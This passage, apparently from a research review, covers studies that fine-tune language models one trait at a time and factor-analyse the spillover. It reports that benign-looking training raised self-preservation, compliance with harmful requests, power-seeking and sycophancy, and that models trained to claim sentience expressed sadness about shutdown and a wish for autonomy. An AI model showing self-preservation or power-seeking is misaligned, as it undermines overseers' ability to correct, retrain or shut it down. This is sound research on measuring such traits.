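The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The third, contextual harm, may be an artefact of scoring. Only two of the eight benchmarks define it, and they are the only ones that score answers by matching text strings, so a model that refuses in unusual words could score badly on both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three, but their results clearly count against a single factor.

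### Stability across tasks

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tested whether their factors held when the tasks changed, which none of the studies above did. They collected records of 80 models working as agents on 12 kinds of task, from software engineering to dialogue, and measured 318 features of what the models did and wrote. They kept the 79 features that distinguished models from one another and stayed fairly consistent within and across tasks.

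Two action factors measured how much a model states plans and how much it analyses what it has just seen. Four wording factors measured, among other things, how often it writes "we" and "please" and how often it uses absolute words such as "never". Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. The two action factors kept a congruence of at least 0.97 in every repeat. The congruence of the weakest wording factor fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks, and the factor had no match without the dialogue tasks.

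The action factors are stable partly because many of the features used to derive them overlap, such as the share of steps spent planning and the chance that one planning step follows another. The labels are also noisy. A language model classified each step, and its agreement with a human annotator on a small sample was low (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

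These factors describe working style rather than misalignment, and they hardly correlate with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. But the method would suit the general alignment factor, since leaving out one developer at a time would show whether that factor depends on a few companies.

### Raising one trait at a time

Released models differ in too many ways for comparing them to show how traits are connected within one model. Hunter and colleagues therefore altered one trait at a time in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

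They tried to raise each of 24 traits in up to four ways: a system prompt asking for the trait, eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. For seven traits, they also fine-tuned versions to show less of the trait. They discarded 24 of the 240 runs because the targeted trait had hardly moved in the intended direction.

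They then scored every version on every trait. The spillover from trait A to trait B is:

S(A → B) = z_B(after raising A) − z_B(before)

To calculate z_B, they convert each judge score s, from 0 to 100, to logit((s + 0.5) / 101), average the results over the questions about trait B, and divide by the standard deviation of individual answers. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a trait that is already strong in the original model can still show a change. Before the division, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40, while a rise from 89 to 99 counts as 2.14.

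Fine-tuning for some harmless-looking traits also raised worrying ones in all three models. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest such effect. Fine-tuning for rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62.

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a precedent for the sentience result in earlier research. Models trained on claims of consciousness expressed sadness about shutdown and a wish for autonomy, although the training text mentioned neither. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

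### Three behavioural factors

For the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues used the 19 traits with the clearest counterparts in human psychology. This left out compliance with harmful requests, so the results don't show where that behaviour belongs. Their cases were the 73 to 89 successful versions of each model. They extracted three factors, which together account for about half of the variance:

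| Factor | Traits and average loadings |
|---|---|
| First | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk-taking 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| Second | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| Third | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

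Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not load clearly on any factor.

The study tested stability by comparing each model's factors with the average of the matching factors in the other two models. Every congruence coefficient was at least 0.92, while the 95th percentile for shuffled data was 0.58. By the usual standards, the factors are at least similar in all three models. No other study has shown such close agreement between models on several behavioural traits at once.

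Two of the three models are versions of Qwen, so their comparison with Nemotron is the most informative, and it also reached 0.92. But all three models learned from the same example answers, mostly written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the examples of narcissism also showed a taste for risk, every model would have learned both, and the factor would come from the examples. Hunter and colleagues screened their questions for such overlap, but they acknowledge that their examples never isolate a single trait.

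An earlier version of their experiment shows that the results can depend heavily on which model wrote the training examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models had written without being asked to show any trait. With answers from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits correlated at 0.90 with the differences between Qwen's traits and Llama's own. The correlation was 0.71 with answers from GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38, no better than chance, with answers from Nemotron. Training each model on examples written by a different model would be a harder test of the three factors.

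### Where the factors depart from human traits

In HEXACO, greed, flattery and entitlement lie at the low end of Honesty-Humility, so narcissism, power-seeking, acquiring resources and sycophancy should load negatively on the same factor as honesty-humility. In these models, these four traits did group together as expected, but on a different factor from honesty-humility, which grouped with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

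Traits that load mainly on different factors can still be correlated, because a trait can load on more than one factor. Narcissism's loading of 0.86 on the first factor accounts for 74% of its variance, so its loading on the honesty factor could be as strong as −0.51. Hunter and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated. A rotation that allows correlated factors would give a fairer comparison with HEXACO.

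Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. This asymmetry also suggests that the two traits are somewhat separate.

The results fit the dark factor no better. It would group spitefulness with narcissism and power-seeking, but training for narcissism or power-seeking barely changed spitefulness (−0.05 and +0.12, respectively). Training for spitefulness did raise power-seeking by 0.43 and punitiveness by 0.65. In Lulla and colleagues' questionnaire-trained models, by contrast, the dark traits had all risen together.

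Hunter and colleagues also tested how closely the models resemble humans across all 24 traits. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of research on how human traits correlate and had it predict every spillover from fine-tuning. The predictions correlated with the actual spillovers at 0.32, and at 0.41 for the 58 cases with the strongest human evidence. The three models' spillovers agreed with one another at about 0.69, so the human pattern captures some, but not most, of what is predictable.

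Even 0.32 may overstate the contribution of human psychology. Claude did about as well when it predicted the spillovers without any theory (0.34 to 0.35), so many of the successes could come from a general sense of which traits sound alike. The predictions also failed where no human equivalent exists. For spillover onto self-preservation, they correlated at −0.14 with the actual results. Cooperation training made models less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what research on people suggests.

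### The effect of method and drift

The way researchers change a trait has a large effect on what else changes. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning:

| Predictor | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of all other fine-tunes of the model | 0.58 |
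| Reinforcement learning in the same model | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The same pair of traits in reverse | 0.18 |

Spillover from fine-tuning was easier to predict from fine-tuning a different model than from using another method on the same model. This may be partly because the fine-tuned models shared example answers. But reinforcement learning used no example answers, and its spillover was also easiest to predict from reinforcement learning in other models (0.63). If the trait structure belonged to the model alone, the spillover should depend less on the method.

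The three factors come from data pooled across all the methods, so they may not hold for each method separately. When the versions fine-tuned to raise a trait were analyzed as a separate group, they supported only one or two factors, but there were too few of them to tell whether fine-tuning involves fewer dimensions. This matters for emergent misalignment, which arises from fine-tuning. The study included no versions fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, two kinds of data that can cause it.

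The third predictor in the table measures drift, the change that occurs whichever trait researchers target. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tune made the model more likely to claim sentience (+0.72), more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.56) and less caring towards the user (−0.99). Fine-tuning on neutral data moved these traits in the same directions, but less far. The drift still matched the direction of the base model fairly strongly (0.72) after Hunter and colleagues allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale.

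Drift could produce its own factor. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average spillover before the factor analysis, which removes drift only if every version drifts equally far. Suppose version i changes the traits by tᵢd + uᵢ, where d is the direction of the drift, tᵢ is how far the version drifts, and uᵢ is everything else. Subtracting the average leaves (tᵢ − t̄)d of the drift. If tᵢ and uᵢ are unrelated, this adds Var(t)ddᵀ to the covariance matrix of the traits, the same term that a factor with loadings proportional to d would add.

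Drift alone probably does not explain any of the three factors, because in Qwen3.5-9B it affects traits from both the first and second factors. Researchers could check this by calculating the congruence between the drift and each factor's loadings.

### One factor or three

The two main studies seem to disagree, since Petrova and Burden found one general factor and Hunter and colleagues found three. Some of the difference comes from their methods. Petrova and Burden reported an unrotated first component, while Hunter and colleagues used varimax rotation, which tends to divide a general factor among several. But the three factors together explain only about half of the variance, so rotation alone cannot account for the difference.

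The studies also measured different traits. Every behaviour on Petrova and Burden's list has a good end and a bad end, and a developer would want to improve all of them. Hunter and colleagues included traits that are not clearly good or bad, such as risk-taking and utilitarian ethics. They also had three times as many cases, which makes smaller factors easier to detect.

The most important difference between the studies may be what they compared. Changing one trait in one model can separate behaviours that vary together across released models because of company policy, so both results could be correct. A single score might be enough to rank released models, but a developer who wants to know what a new round of training has changed would need at least three scores.

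In neither study did self-preservation clearly belong to any factor. In Hunter and colleagues' analysis, its strongest average loading was only −0.07, and the factor it loaded on most varied between models. Yet benign training raised it more often than any other concerning trait. A model's scores on the main factors would therefore give little warning of a rise in self-preservation, so it needs to be tested separately.

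### Behavioural factors and activation directions

If the behavioural factors came from a few internal dimensions, fine-tuning for traits on the same factor should shift activations in similar directions. Hunter and colleagues tested this only in their earlier experiment with 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base. They measured each fine-tune's average activation shift at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts.

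All 276 cosine similarities between these shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because of the shared axis described earlier. With this axis removed, traits with opposite effects on behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs of traits (p = 0.68). Of the six factors in the earlier behavioural data, only empathy had a clear counterpart in the activations. Results at layers 18 and 27 were similar.

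The shared axis is not enough to explain this failure. It makes up about 52% of each shift's length but only about 27% of the squared length, so the shifts could still differ considerably between traits. The result is evidence against the simplest version of a shared trait structure, in which training for a trait moves activations along one line whatever the model is writing about, and training for the opposite trait moves them back.

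This test does not rule out internal counterparts to the behavioural factors. A model trained to be greedy may represent greed only when there is something to gain, which is rare in neutral prompts. The average shift also includes everything else the model learned from the 50 examples, such as their style, and each fine-tuning was run only once. The comparison of opposites was indirect because caring about humans and acquiring resources are different traits, each with its own training data. No one has repeated the test with the three factors that recurred across models.

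The newer data would allow a better analysis. Researchers could record activations while the 73 to 89 versions of each model answer the trait questions, project them onto persona directions for the 19 traits, and factor-analyse the projections. They could then compare the loadings directly with the behavioural ones. For the seven traits that Hunter and colleagues trained in both directions, they could also check whether raising and lowering the same trait shifts activations in opposite directions.
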